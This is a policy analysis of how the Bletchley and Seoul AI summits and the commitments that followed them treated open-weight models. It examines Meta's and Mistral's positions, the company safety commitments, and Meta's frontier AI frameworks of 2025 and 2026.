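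Mozilla also belonged to a different group of critics, who thought the summit gave too much room to companies. NEN lists it among the signatories of an open letter complaining about the exclusion of civil society. During the summit, some of the invited campaigners and researchers published their own message, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), asking governments to regulate harms that AI was already causing instead of concentrating narrowly on frontier models. These critics wanted more regulation of AI, while Meta and Mistral mostly wanted less regulation of models. Both groups objected to the agenda, but not all of the critics were campaigning for open weights.

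### LeCun's accusation

LeCun had been much less diplomatic on X than in the statement he signed. On 29 October he answered a post by Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the dangers of AI. Tegmark had written that arguments about existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". In his reply, which DailyAI reproduced, LeCun accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, which means bending the rules of an industry to suit the companies already in it. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* gives the third name as Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, but the post names Amodei.

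LeCun also told Tegmark that three scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Tegmark himself, were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to outlaw open research and development in AI. (Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science.) If such a ban took effect, LeCun expected a few companies from the American West Coast and China to control AI, and through it most of what people read and see.

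Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, went further. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported him as saying that large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with open source. But LeCun, in a post quoted by VentureBeat, said that he had not accused anyone of lying and that some of these leaders were "genuinely worried", though wrong. LeCun's version of the charge is easier to defend, because a rule can protect established companies even if the people who ask for it are sincere.

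In a CNBC interview carried in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He listed several kinds of risk, from misinformation and bias to systems that people can't control, and argued that governments should start work before the worst dangers were close. He described misuse as a question of "proliferation" and "access to these systems". He did not call for a ban on open models in the interview, but anyone who sees misuse that way will find open weights hard to accept.

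Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which did not fit the theory that big companies had invented it. He was right that commercial interest cannot explain his own view, but companies could still have used the fears he expressed. LeCun told him that he and Bengio were helping those companies "inadvertently".

Hinton also attacked the case for openness. According to Benzinga, LeCun had asked whether open source could have stopped Skynet, the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films. Hinton jokingly suggested open-sourcing nuclear weapons too, "to make them safer". The comparison holds only if a published model is dangerous enough to resemble a weapon, which the two men disagreed about.

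On 1 November LeCun clarified that he opposed regulating research and development, especially through limits on computing power. He accepted regulation of products, and considered it necessary where lives depend on them, as with driving assistance. But publishing a model's weights can be either research or the release of a product. LeCun grouped open models with open research and open code, which he thought governments should leave alone. Yet anyone who downloads the weights can use them immediately, and nothing they do afterwards has to go through a company that a regulator could inspect.

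The accusation of lobbying had some basis. CNBC reported that Google DeepMind was closely informing the British government's approach before the summit, so at least one of the companies LeCun named had access. Meta also had access, and it had a commercial interest in fewer restrictions. *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023), an Associated Press report published by The Star, described technology leaders on both sides as lobbying hard for rules that would favour them. It is harder to show that the three men wanted open models banned. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on the chips and methods that help China build powerful open-weight models, but stopped short of a blanket ban. This does not establish what he wanted in 2023, but it shows that people worried about open models can support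 policies other than a blanket ban.

### Clegg and Mensch

Nick Clegg made Meta's political case. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, he called concerns about open models exaggerated (LBC, 2023, *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’*). Shortly before the summit, he compared fears about AI to earlier moral panics over video games and the bicycle, and warned against regulating too early (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*). The comparison does little to show that AI is safe, since some new technologies have turned out to be dangerous. His point about timing was stronger, because nobody at Bletchley had good measurements of the risks they were discussing.

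Meta repeated these arguments inside the summit. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and described it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He recalled a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" about what the dangers were. Meta, he wrote, had brought the optimistic view "in force", with LeCun making the scientific case and Clegg the political one. Martin placed himself between the camps. He worried that governments might spend too much effort on a remote catastrophe, as he thought they once had with cyberattacks, but he considered the summit worthwhile.

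In early October, Mensch said that Mistral's models were tools, "almost as a programming language", and that the developers who build applications with them should make those applications safe, as Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported. He attended the Bletchley Park summit, according to Innovators Under 35's *Arthur Mensch* (2024). Two weeks after the summit, he applied the same reasoning to the European Union's draft AI Act. In remarks quoted by Willison (2023), he pointed out that governments ban malware but do not regulate the programming language C, even though someone could write malware in it.

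Mensch's division of responsibility makes sense for a bank that builds a customer service assistant on an open model, because the bank knows what the assistant is for and can test it for that purpose. It works less well when the person building the application is the attacker. Unlike C, a capable model can also write part of the malware itself, for someone who could not have written it alone. Mensch answered that governments should penalise malware and strengthen the networks it attacks. This position is coherent, but it relies heavily on those defences working.

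He was also less cautious than the Mozilla statement he had signed. In a 2024 interview with TIME, he said that he did not see "any risk associated with open sourcing models", only benefits.

### Open models in the official texts

On 1 November the participants split into eight roundtables. The British government published short summaries of the points raised in each, and said these were not government policy. The next day it published a longer summary as chair of the summit. The Bletchley Declaration was the only document that all the governments present agreed to.

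| Text | Risks of open models | Benefits of open models |
|---|---|---|
| British discussion paper | Cheap to modify, hard to monitor | Innovation and research, including on safety |
| Roundtable 2, on unpredictable advances | Misuse; no way to withdraw a dangerous model | Transparency and research |
| Roundtable 7, on international action | Can spread quickly | None given |
| Roundtable 8, on science | None given | None given |
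| Chair's summary | Possible particular risks for safety | Possible innovation and transparency |
| Bletchley Declaration | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The passage most critical of open release comes from Roundtable 2, whose brief included open source. Its summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), notes that it is "impossible to withdraw an open access model with dangerous capabilities once released". The participants thought this deserved "particular concern" because of possible misuse. But the same point begins with the benefits of open models and ends with a call for "an open discussion" to balance these against the risks. The group did not recommend restricting open release.

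Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired the group, was more doubtful when he reported back. He said his generation of computer scientists had gained a great deal from open-source systems such as Linux, but that with large AI models "we have to think about whether the paradigm for open source can ...". ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* also quotes Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of technology, who wanted countries to make AI "available to the public under open-source terms". The two most prominent Chinese speakers leaned in opposite directions on open source, and Wu's support for it was part of a larger appeal to give developing countries more say over AI.

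In Roundtable 8, Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, chaired a discussion of what scientists should do. The group wanted people to "discuss open and closed release but not too heatedly", and added that the size of the model matters. This suggests some participants wanted to treat small and large open models differently, though the summary gives no size threshold.

Two of the group's other requests would have caused more difficulty for open-weight developers. It wanted AI systems to have "non-removable off switches", and it wanted the burden of proving safety to stay with the companies that supply AI. Someone who has a model's weights and controls the computer can usually remove a switch the developer added. Yet the same summary includes a warning about the concentration of power that came with the internet, and concentration of power was one of the openness advocates'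 main themes.

Roundtable 7 mentioned open models only in passing, as systems that can spread quickly between countries. The brief for Roundtable 6, on national policy, included both licensing and open-source models, but its published points cover neither. The summary of Roundtable 1, on misuse, doesn't mention open models. It gives GPT-4, a closed model, as its example of a system that already made attacks slightly easier.

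Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who took part in some of the roundtables, said afterwards that there was "no real consensus" about open source, which fits the written record. She compared the arguments for it to "saying anyone can have a gun", but also thought that a ban would hand all the power to big companies.

Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, was much clearer. According to Wodecki, he told Politico that there was "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way", because he wanted AI to reach developing countries. Brock welcomed the remark. The interview did not bind the government, but the host country's second most senior minister had sided with the openness advocates during the summit.

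The chair's summary of 2 November includes one sentence on the subject. The UK government recorded "a debate about open-source models", which might pose particular risks but might also promote innovation and transparency, including in safety techniques. The summary lists the debate among more ambitious policies that participants planned to discuss again at later meetings.

The Bletchley Declaration does not mention open models, open source or model weights. The governments that signed it said developers of frontier AI had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to publish plans for monitoring and reducing harmful capabilities. That could cover open-weight developers, but in November 2023 it would have covered few if any, because the frontier was GPT-4 and Llama 2, according to The Decoder, performed at about the level of GPT-3.5.

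It is unclear why the declaration does not mention open models. Governments may have disagreed about them and left the subject out, or they may have thought that a short declaration of principles did not need it. Advocates of openness avoided criticism of open models in the one text that governments endorsed, but they did not get the models' benefits recognized.

### Whether Bletchley treated open source as a threat

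Mozilla published *A Third Way on AI* (2023) five days after the summit. Mozilla called the ideas that dominated the meeting "less encouraging" than those in President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week as the summit. It objected to the reliance on companies to regulate themselves and to "nods" towards licensing large language models. It also warned that some people were using the fear of existential risk to propose measures that would "shut down open-source AI". Mozilla did not attribute those proposals to the governments at Bletchley, but a reader could easily conclude that the summit had treated open source as a threat.

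The documents support part of that conclusion. The agenda gave most attention to the harms that make open weights hardest to defend, and Roundtable 2 expressed particular concern about open models. According to the chair's summary, some participants also suggested that governments might in certain circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. Such a rule would be harder for open-weight developers to meet, because they could not cite later monitoring or withdrawal as evidence of safety.

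But none of these texts proposes banning open models or restricting them as a class. When officials or participants discussed open release at any length, they included its benefits. Mozilla's fear about licensing had some basis, since the organisers had put licensing on the programme, but the points published from that session did not mention it. It is fairer to say that the summit treated open release as an unsolved problem and gave more attention to its dangers than to its advantages.

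The openness advocates can take only limited credit for this outcome. The government published its discussion paper on 25 October, before LeCun's post and Mozilla's statement, so neither could have prompted the passage on the benefits of openness unless it was added when the government later updated the paper. Both also came too late to have much effect on the Declaration, which governments agreed on 1 November. Earlier lobbying may have mattered more. LeCun had argued for open code and trained models before a US Senate committee on 19 September, according to NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*, and Clegg had been making similar arguments since July.

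Open-weight developers most plausibly influenced the chair's summary, which reports a debate that Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and others had been invited to join. Their influence is uncertain even there, because the British government did not record who said what and Wu also spoke in favour of open source.

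## What the Bletchley and Seoul company commitments ask of open-weight developers

Governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration. Companies that build AI models made separate voluntary commitments, first around the Bletchley summit and then in more detail at Seoul six months later. None singles out companies that publish model weights, but some are much harder to keep for a model that anyone can download, and one stops applying once the weights are public.

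### The safety policies for Bletchley

Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked several leading companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, from testing to the protection of model weights. A government press release listed six companies, and the government's web page of policies lists a seventh, the American start-up Inflection. Both lists include Meta but not Mistral, which was only a few months old at the time. It is unclear whether the government had asked Mistral.

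On the same day, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of suggested good practices that addresses open release much more directly than the companies' later commitments at Seoul. It classes open-sourcing a model as "irreversible deployment" and advises companies to try small or reversible releases first. A company could follow this advice by offering a new model through a hosted service, watching how people misuse it, and publishing the weights some months later. This would delay the open release and require the company to pay for hosting.

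The government also advised developers to let outside evaluators fine-tune a model and test a version without safeguards, because people who download an open model can do both. It warned that open models cannot be recalled after release and that users can modify them, but added that the benefits for researchers, including safety researchers, may sometimes outweigh these risks.

The chapter on misuse covers filters, bans, identity checks and the rapid withdrawal of a faulty model. Officials wrote it for hosted models and acknowledged that many of these measures are unavailable to a company that publishes weights. Almost the only measure they suggested for such a company was trying to enforce its licence. They also stressed that everything in the document was optional.

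Meta (2023) answered with a policy based largely on Llama 2. The government had suggested that companies set risk thresholds in advance as part of responsible scaling. Under that heading, Meta described its research teams and its earlier promises to the White House but gave no thresholds. It reported that it had tested whether Llama 2 could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". It did not describe a test with the mitigations removed, the most important test for a model people can modify.

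Meta's whole answer on monitoring misuse after release was "See response above". The earlier response lists ways for others to contact Meta, including a form for reporting risky output and an email address for reporting licence breaches. These may bring in useful reports from honest users but will not reveal someone who misuses Llama on a private computer. Meta did accept that "not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences", so it had not promised to publish everything it built.

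In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues counted 42 practices in the government's menu and concluded that the leading companies were falling short of it. Their review covered closed developers too, so open release cannot explain all the gaps.

### Government testing before release

Mistral did join Meta at the next step, the session on safety testing on 2 November 2023, where ten governments and the European Union met ten companies and company divisions. According to the UK government's outcome statement, governments would build up their own ability to test new models before and after deployment, and Britain's AI Safety Institute would try to be ready for the models of 2024.

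Rishi Sunak described the result in stronger terms. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he called it a "landmark agreement" to test new models "before they are released", and welcomed the companies' willingness to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. In the published statement, no company promises to hand over a particular model or to delay a release until the testers have finished. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. The statement gives governments no way to enforce the agreement.

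Mistral and Meta also joined later than some of the closed developers. Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* that Sunak had announced in June 2023 a promise by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to give British researchers early access to their models.

The participants did not say how testing should work for open models, for which the test before release is the last one that can prevent harm. Once the weights are published, the institute can download them and test the model thoroughly, but it can only warn people about what it finds.

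A useful test before release also requires more access than a customer has. AISI has explained that sending a model questions and reading its answers is useful, but that auditors cannot assess the risk from modified versions this way. To do that, they need the weights, or at least a secure way to fine-tune the model, before the company releases it. The government had asked for this access in its menu a week before the November statement, but the statement does not mention it.

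Part of the statement suited open-weight developers. The participants called safety a shared responsibility and said that people who deploy and use AI systems must also ensure safe use, much as Mensch had argued in October. Under the statement, though, the original developers are also responsible for testing their models and for the technical means of reducing risk, so Mistral could not leave safety entirely to its customers.

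AISI later reported "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before deployment, but did not name them in that passage. Participation was still voluntary in September 2026, when a campaigner complained that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Closed developers can also skip the tests, but they can still submit the model after release and act on the results.

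### What the companies promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are more specific. The text, which AGORA reproduces, starts with a list of existing good practice, such as attacking one's own models to find their weaknesses. Eight numbered clauses follow, in which the companies promise to:

- assess severe risks throughout a model's life (clause I);
- set thresholds for intolerable risk (II);
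- explain how they will keep risk within the thresholds (III);
- decide in advance what to do if a model reaches one (IV);
- keep improving these methods (V);
- assign staff and resources to the work (VI);
- tell the public how they are carrying it out (VII);
- explain what part outsiders play (VIII).

These commitments cover only frontier models, so a company that publishes a model somewhat behind the best closed ones has no obligations under them for that model, however many people download it. An open model that matches the best closed ones is subject to the same commitments as they are. The signatories did not agree on a test for whether one model matches another, or on who should decide, so in practice each company judges this for itself.

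Model weights come up twice in the commitments. In the list of good practice, the companies promise security measures "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", and Clause III mentions security controls for "unreleased model weights". These duties end when a company publishes the weights, because it can no longer keep them secret.

It would be a strained reading of "proprietary" to say that the signatories promised to secure weights they release openly. Meta's Llama weights are arguably still proprietary after release, because Meta owns them and licenses them on its own terms. But guarding them against theft would achieve nothing when anyone can download them, and clause III refers only to unreleased weights.

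Open-weight developers still have to protect their weights before release. This matters most when a company finds a new model too dangerous to publish, because the weights could do great harm if an employee leaked them. The security commitments cover theft and leaks but do not restrict the company's own decision to publish.

Companies have the most freedom in setting the thresholds. Under clause II, each company decides at what level a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A footnote lets it define that level using the model's capabilities, an estimate of the risk, the safeguards in place, how people will get access to the model, or other factors. Tech Monitor noted at the time that the companies had not agreed on a common, precise definition.

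The commitments place some limits on this freedom. Companies should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. They should explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Open weights help with this assessment because outside researchers can repeat the company's tests on the model itself. But a company could meet all of these requirements with a threshold that its rivals consider far too high. The preamble also allows companies to change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

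The commitments do not forbid open release or require a company to be able to recall a model. Signatories have promised to decide on release by a published method and to respect the result, but each chooses its own standard. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* therefore slightly overstates signatories' discretion when it describes the decision to release weights as resting "solely on the judgment of their developers", without shared standards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes to fill the gap in shared standards with tiers of release, in which a developer could make a model more open as it demonstrated that this was safe.

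### Where the commitments still bind

Some of the promises are demanding for an open-weight developer, although none mentions openness. In clause I, companies agree to consider how well their safeguards reduce the risks from "foreseeable use and misuse". Anyone who publishes weights can foresee that some users will remove the safeguards. Transformer found thousands of model versions on Hugging Face with every protection removed. A developer that tests only the official version, with its safeguards intact, has therefore not assessed the misuse it should expect.

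Clause IV contains the strongest promise. Companies will develop and deploy a model further only if they judge that the risk left after mitigation is below their thresholds. In extreme cases, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories did not define "deploy", but it probably includes releasing a model's weights. The British government had listed open-sourcing among the stages of deployment seven months earlier, and the promise would make little sense if a company could avoid it by giving the model away. A lawyer might still argue that publishing a file is different from running a service.

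Clause V creates a difficulty for open-weight developers that the signatories did not address. It asks companies to monitor whether their mitigations are still adequate and identify new ones as needed, so that risks stay below the thresholds. This is the closest the commitments come to requiring that a company be able to withdraw its models. A company that hosts its model can keep doing this monitoring and mitigation after launch, but an open-weight developer can't update the copies that misusers already have. It can take the promise seriously only by leaving a wide margin of safety before it publishes the model.

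### A model with removable safeguards

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the threshold. A company that has signed the Seoul commitments trains a frontier model and plans to publish the weights. It gives beginners 100 laboratory problems that stand in for the steps of making a dangerous pathogen. With its safeguards on, the model helps the beginners solve two. After testers spend a day fine-tuning the safeguards away, it helps the beginners solve 40. The best open model already available, fine-tuned the same way, helps them solve 36.

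The footnote would allow the company to define its threshold in any of these ways:

| Threshold for publishing weights (invented) | Result to compare with it | May the company publish? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 problems solved, safeguards on | 2 | Yes |
| More than 30 problems solved, safeguards removed | 40 | No |
| More than 10 problems beyond the best existing open model, safeguards removed from both | 4 | Yes |

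A threshold measured with the safeguards on is hard to defend. The footnote allows companies to take account of "implemented safeguards", but under clause I they must also consider whether the safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. The company's own testers removed these safeguards in a day, so relying on the figure of two would mean ignoring clause I.

The other two thresholds are both reasonable readings of the commitments, but they give opposite answers. The company can't publish the model if it judges the model by its full ability, but it can if it judges only the risk the model adds to what people already have. Under the second threshold, the next company could also publish a model that solves a few more problems, so risk could build up gradually. The commitments don't specify which threshold a company should choose. A government could object through its advisory role in setting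 thresholds, but the company could decline the advice.

If the commitments bar a company from publishing a model's weights, it could still offer the model through a service that screens requests and bans misusers, provided tests showed that this reduced the risk enough. It could also train a new version without the dangerous material. The promise not to deploy at all applies only when no mitigation is enough. So when publishing the weights is too risky, the commitments can amount to a promise by an open-weight developer to act like a closed one, which includes guarding the weights.

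Suppose instead that the company releases a model that is under the threshold for added risk, and three months later someone discovers a fine-tuning method that raises the new model's score from 40 problems to 70. The same method barely improves the older open model. The new model is then far over the company's threshold, and the company cannot bring it back under. If the company tested honestly, it kept its promise at release, but it still caused the kind of risk it had called intolerable. A careful company would try to allow for such discoveries before release, but nobody knows how large an allowance would be enough.

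### Where the wording came from

The Seoul text's wording about weights is older than any of the summits, which is a reason not to read the text simply as a success for Meta and its allies. Three features could support that reading: published weights fall outside the security promises, the companies choose their own thresholds, and the text does not mention that open release is irreversible.

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise to invest in safeguards "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The Seoul signatories used the same phrase ten months later.

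The eight good practices listed at the start of the Seoul commitments match the eight White House commitments in order, often word for word. The UK government acknowledged in its press release that the Seoul text built on the White House commitments and a G7 code of conduct.

The White House text also includes an explanation that the Seoul version lacks. Companies would treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", limit access to staff who need it, and store the weights securely "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release". This wording treats the weights as a trade secret, which suited OpenAI and Anthropic at least as well as Meta. The word "unreleased" may simply reflect that a published file is no longer secret.

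Meta could still have influenced the phrase in 2023. It wrote in its Bletchley policy that the White House commitments were "built with input from leading AI companies". It did not say what each company had contributed, and six other companies had signed the same text, most of them better known for closed models. The phrase cannot have come from the later campaign by openness advocates, because LeCun's accusation and the Mozilla statement came more than three months after the White House announcement.

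The rest of the Seoul text draws on the list of safety practices that the British government published in October 2023. That list includes thresholds and the idea of withholding a dangerous model, both of which are missing from the White House commitments. Its definition of frontier AI is also almost the same as the one in the Seoul text.

| | White House, July 2023 | British menu, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
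|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More powerful than any yet released | Match or exceed the most advanced | Match or exceed the most advanced |
| Risk thresholds | None | Suggested | Promised; each company sets its own |
| Holding back a dangerous model | Not mentioned | Prepare to pause | Promised in extreme cases |
| Irreversibility of open release | Not mentioned | Discussed; try reversible release first | Not mentioned |

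The Seoul commitments are stricter for an open-weight developer than the White House commitments were. In 2023, Meta promised the White House that it would test models more powerful than GPT-4, which excluded Llama 2. At Seoul, it accepted duties for models that only match the frontier, and agreed not to deploy a model whose risks it could not reduce enough.

The Seoul text is less demanding of open developers than the British menu, however. It omits the menu's advice to try reversible releases first and to let evaluators test a model without its safeguards. These omissions are the best textual evidence for the theory that openness advocates shaped the commitments. The advocates had a motive to remove these points, and Meta had a chance to see them early, because the government showed the menu to the companies publishing policies before releasing it. But the government's list of contributors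 consists mostly of research institutes and safety organisations, and includes no company that publishes model weights.

But the Seoul text is much shorter than the menu, and it also omits a lot of advice that was inconvenient for closed developers, including identity checks on customers, plans for rapidly withdrawing hosted models, and reports to governments before training a new model. The menu's praise for open models is missing too, though openness advocates would presumably have liked to keep it. These other omissions make it harder to infer that someone cut the passages about open release to please Meta.

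The wording of the Seoul text suited open-weight developers, but the record doesn't show that they obtained it. No draft of the text or account by someone who negotiated it has turned up, though some may exist. In the companies' statements on the day, neither Clegg nor the Technology Innovation Institute described asking for a change to the wording.

A simpler explanation for the flexibility is also available. Britain and South Korea wanted many companies to sign, and a detailed rule on almost any subject would have given at least one of them a reason to refuse. The 16 that signed came from six countries, including the United States and China. Nine had already signed the White House commitments. These were the original seven signatories plus Cohere and IBM, which ExecutiveBiz's *8 Companies Commit to White House's Responsible AI Development Efforts* lists among a second group. The familiar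 list of good practice required nothing new of these nine. The other seven, including Mistral, had not signed the White House text, and six of them were based outside the United States.

The wording fits this explanation well. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight clauses, on subjects such as outside testing and the role of governments, which have little to do with open weights. Closed developers liked the flexibility too. Anna Makanju of OpenAI was "particularly glad" that companies would refine their approaches as the science developed. Gillian Hadfield, a Canadian law professor rather than a developer, also praised the room for change as the technology evolved.

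The two explanations overlap, because Meta, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute were among the companies whose signatures the hosts wanted. A clause requiring every signatory to be able to recall its models would probably have driven all three away, and the drafters must have known it. So open-weight developers could have affected the result without lobbying anyone. A draft with such a clause, or a negotiator's account of why it was never written, would show whether this happened.

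## How Meta and Mistral carried out the Seoul commitments

Meta and Mistral both promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before the summit. It replaced that framework in April 2026, and six months later it published the weights of one of its leading models. Mistral had not published a framework by the end of 2025. The Paris summit had no session to check which companies had kept the promise, so the evidence comes from the companies' own documents and from outside groups that track them.

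### Meta's framework of February 2025

Meta first identified the catastrophes it wanted to prevent, then considered which models might help cause them. Its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) lists six such outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. One is an automated break-in to a company network protected by best-practice security. Another is the spread of known weapons to people with low or moderate skill. The list does not include loss of control, one of the two main worries at Bletchley.

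Meta listed an outcome only if it met four conditions. Meta had to be able to describe a plausible path to the outcome and simulate part of that path. The harm had to be catastrophic, and it had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The outcome also had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause it at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using existing tools. This condition makes marginal risk a requirement for listing an outcome.

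For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios, each describing an essential step towards the catastrophe and who might use a model to take it. In one, a small group with modest skills learns to carry out complex laboratory work reliably. Meta's testers first check whether a new model has the abilities the scenario requires, such as writing a complete laboratory protocol. If it does, they test further, sometimes with an uplift study, which compares people using the model with a control group who have only textbooks, the internet and existing AI models.

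Meta then assigns the model to one of three levels:

- **Critical:** the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough for the planned release. Meta stops development.
- **High:** the model gives significant help towards a scenario but does not enable it. Meta does not release the model.
- **Moderate:** the model gives no significant help. Meta can release it.

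A model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario would not happen without that particular model. Read literally, this test is very hard to meet, because if a rival's model would serve the attacker just as well, neither model uniquely enables the scenario. *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, commends Meta for keeping its promise to publish but objects that the meaning of "uniquely" is unclear.

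"Significant" is vague too. Meta gave no figure for it, explaining that the science of testing was not yet good enough, and left the final judgement to senior managers. Meta was probably being honest about the science, but the Seoul signatories had promised to make it possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, and an outsider could not tell whether a model had crossed Meta's.

A model could also move down from the critical level without being changed. Meta would pause development and look for other barriers to the catastrophe, since each scenario covers only one essential step. If it found one, it would add a scenario for that barrier and test the model again. The reasoning is sound if the barrier is real, because a group that can design a pathogen but cannot grow it does not have a weapon. However, Meta would be judging whether the barrier was real while it had an expensive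 model at stake.

### Meta's case for open release

In the framework, Meta argues for openness mostly on the grounds that publishing weights lets outsiders see how a model works and assess its abilities, which also helps Meta improve its own tests. The company said it intended to keep releasing models openly. For any model below the critical level, it would weigh benefits against risks, though it admitted it could not measure either very well.

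The framework does little to address the problems specific to open weights. Meta promised to test models with the tools an attacker might add, but did not explicitly promise to retrain a model as an attacker would. Meta's examples of safeguards include filtering misuse and blocking users in certain countries, both of which work only while Meta or a partner runs the model. It listed better monitoring of open models after release as a subject for research. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called the safeguards unpromising and the cybersecurity thresholds very high.

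Meta's framework also had a gap in coverage. Its introduction covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, as the Seoul commitments do, but its glossary covered only models that exceed them. Under the glossary's definition, Meta could have published a model equal to the best existing one without applying the framework. When Meta revised the definition in 2026, it quoted the glossary's narrower version as the old one.

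### One model under two kinds of threshold

Many other developers set thresholds by what a model can do, regardless of what else is available. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes these capability thresholds as the most common kind for biological risk, because companies can measure capabilities more easily than risks. In its earlier *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the industry body conceded that capability thresholds alone may miss how people will use a system.

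A hypothetical example, with invented numbers, shows where the two approaches lead to different conclusions. A company that plans to publish a model's weights asks novices to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that stands in for one step in making a pathogen. The control group uses the internet and existing AI models, and a second group also has the new model, with its refusals trained away. Under a capability framework, the company needs stronger safeguards if 40% or more of the second group succeed. The first two rows of the table describe the same model released at different times, and the third describes a weaker one.

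| Case | Control group succeeds | Group with the new model succeeds | Capability threshold of 40% | Meta's 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is first to reach this level | 15% | 50% | Reached | High: do not release |
| Same model, released a year later | 46% | 50% | Reached | Probably moderate: release |
| Weaker model, first of its kind | 15% | 35% | Not reached | Probably high: do not release |

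In the first case, both frameworks stop the open release. The capability framework does so indirectly, by requiring stronger safeguards that a company can put around a hosted model but mostly cannot attach to published weights. Meta's framework stops it because the model adds 35 percentage points, though the model probably isn't critical, since some of the control group managed without it.

A year later the model is just as capable, so the capability threshold still applies. But other companies have caught up, and the model now adds only four points, so Meta could publish the weights under its framework. The weaker model falls below the capability threshold, but Meta would probably hold it back because it adds 20 points to what novices could do before.

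Meta's approach was therefore stricter with models that led the field than with models that followed. This suited Meta, whose open Llama models had usually trailed the best closed ones. But it also allowed danger to build up gradually from one release to the next.

The result also depends on which existing models the control group is allowed to use, which Meta did not specify. If the 46% depended on closed models whose developers would have blocked a real attacker, the open release would help that attacker by far more than four points.

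A company can use both kinds of test, as Wallace and colleagues did for gpt-oss.

### The replacement of April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Meta changed both the threshold and the consequences of reaching it. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model reaches the high level if its release could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, that is, be a material factor in it. A model can be a material factor even if a rival's model would serve the same purpose. The earlier "uniquely enable" test remains only as one of two ways to reach the critical level.

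Meta also changed the baseline, although it did not list this among its key changes. An outcome now counts as net new if people could not bring it about without general-purpose AI. The cybersecurity scenarios likewise compare an attack with what would be possible without frontier AI. This limits the build-up problem, because a danger can still count as new even if earlier AI models already made it possible. The change is incomplete, however, because Meta kept its definition of an uplift study, in which the control group still has existing AI models.

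The prescribed responses to high and critical risk became more permissive. At the high level, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", and at the critical level, "Stop development" became "Develop with mitigations". In both cases, Meta must first show that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. This may change little in practice at the high level, since staff were already supposed to try to reduce the risk to moderate under the 2025 framework. More models now count as dangerous, but Meta has a clearer route to releasing them.

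That route is fairly straightforward for a hosted model, but for open weights it depends on whether the safeguards survive once users can change the model. The new framework is a real improvement on this point. Before an open release, Meta must consider attackers who can train the model further. Its own testers must also train the model on the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do. This is close to what the British government had recommended in 2023. If Meta first offers a model as a closed product and later publishes the weights, it must update its published risk report.

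Meta also set numerical thresholds this time. A model stays at the moderate level for hacking if it solves fewer than 75% of simple challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. A model above the moderate level for biology has to give safe answers to at least 80% of the questions in the BioTIER test, and to at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around its safeguards. Meta calls the biology figures illustrative and says it may raise them for riskier models. Under the current figures, a model could pass while giving unsafe answers to more than half of the questions asked with such tricks. The 40% figure would also mean little for open-weight models unless the tricks included retraining, and Meta did not specify whether they do.

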